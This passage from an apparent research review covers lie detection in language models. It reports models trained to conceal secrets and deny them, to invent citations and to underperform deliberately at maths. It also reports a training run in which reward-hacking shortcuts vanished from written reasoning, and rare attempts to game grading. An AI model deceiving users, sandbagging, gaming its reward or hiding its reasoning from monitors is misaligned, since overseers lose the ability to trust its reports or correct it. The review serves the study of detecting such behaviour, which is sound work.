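Cooney tried to get better labels by training models to hold a secret and checking that they held it. One model, based on Qwen 3.6 27B, learned to treat every user as female. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine endings. If the user asks what gender it thinks they are, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and replies that it has no information. The belief also influenced tasks outside the model's training, where it behaved as intended 78% of the time.

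There were 13 such models, and their hidden habits included inventing academic citations and deliberately doing badly at maths. Cooney compared four lie detectors on these models and on models that had only been prompted to lie. Each detector's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest replies it did not flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

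The accuracy of the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's recipe fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold accounts for some of the loss, as it did when a small Qwen model answered YES to every logic problem. The accuracy of a probe applied after the question "Did you lie?" also fell less, from 0.81 to 0.65. Cooney traced the two declines to different causes by producing the gender secret with a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The first probe still did poorly, so it doesn't seem to detect this style of lie at all. The second scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, which suggests that fine-tuning made the lie harder to detect.

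On prompted lies, however, all four detectors did better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. This suggests that honest and dishonest answers become easier to tell apart as models improve, which is some reason for optimism.

The most accurate detector on the trained models, at 0.82, was another language model that read their written reasoning. But this detector had an advantage, because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the secrets, discarding replies in which the belief didn't appear. This kind of circularity is hard to avoid, since labeling a reply as a lie requires first establishing what the model believes, which already takes a kind of lie detector.

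### Shortcuts that disappear from the reasoning

Written reasoning is a useful source of labels only while it reflects what the model does. In October 2026 Google described a training run that accidentally weakened this connection. A penalty meant for shortcuts, ways of earning reward without doing the task properly, had also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

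During training, terms connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned ones rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run where it was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start.

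This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa report that in tests, Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when tempted to, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

In the accident, as in the marketplace result, training acted on what a model wrote, and the writing became less informative while what it should have reported stayed the same or got worse. But an unmentioned shortcut is an omission, which MASK wouldn't count as a lie. The model may not have represented the shortcut as something to hide. Taking it may have become routine, or training may have removed certain words from the reasoning without creating a plan to conceal the shortcut.

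### Lying or playing a part

An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" knows that it is false but deceives nobody. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that many supposed lies by language models may be similar role-play. In one MASK example, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its character's rigid posture and steady voice, as a novel would. It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

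They asked several models whether they would expect MASK prompts in real use. All except Gemma 3 27B found most kinds much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked what job the prompt's author probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have made the models suspicious, and a model that recognises a scenario as artificial when asked may not recognise this while replying to it. Still, Gemini nearly always dropped the character when told it could stop role-playing.

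If larger models more readily recognise artificial scenarios and play along with them, that could explain some of the negative correlation between compute and honesty. Nobody has tested this on the 27 models.

Other apparent lies seem to be clumsy attempts to obey. Researchers warned models that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user do harm, and required them to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to frustrate the user's plan, which a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model's training to refuse conflicted with the instruction to reply with one letter.

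A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to admit otherwise. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have this effect. If Gemini had accepted the false identity, its statements about itself were honest mistakes, and a test that compares them with what it says in a neutral conversation would wrongly count them as lies. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by excluding prompts that offer new evidence for a falsehood, but a persona can alter beliefs without offering any evidence.

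The claim that models knowingly say false things is better supported on the part of the definition that concerns belief. Models usually give the correct answer when the pressure is absent. Probes that account for compliance still separate truth from falsehood while a model plays a flat-earther, and fine-tuning a model to speak as a historical figure hardly changed how it represented the beliefs of the time. So in many cases the model seems to retain the true answer while it outputs the false one. But an actor can also know the truth while saying something false, so this evidence doesn't show whether the model is acting or lying.

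Whether a model's false statement is deceptive depends on whether the model makes it because of its expected effect on the listener. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player's bluff with a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The player would stop bluffing if the opponent had seen the cards, but the dog might keep whining even if its owner clearly wasn't fooled. Researchers can test a model in the same way by changing what the listener in the scenario knows and checking whether the false statement changes too. Existing benchmarks mostly just compare one statement with one belief. The marketplace assistant may be closer to the dog, since training rewarded it for positive claims whether or not it represented the customer's beliefs.

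The distinction may not matter much to a user who acts on the answer. Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-played falsehood as a lie whenever it contradicts what the default assistant would say, because the user receives the same wrong information. The distinction matters more for tracing the cause. Pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, including dishonest ones, and post-training makes one honest character the default without removing the others. A false statement by a model playing a part is therefore related to the imitative falsehood, and the prompt determines whom the model imitates. A false statement that wins a customer's approval has a different source, because the model was rewarded for it after pretraining.
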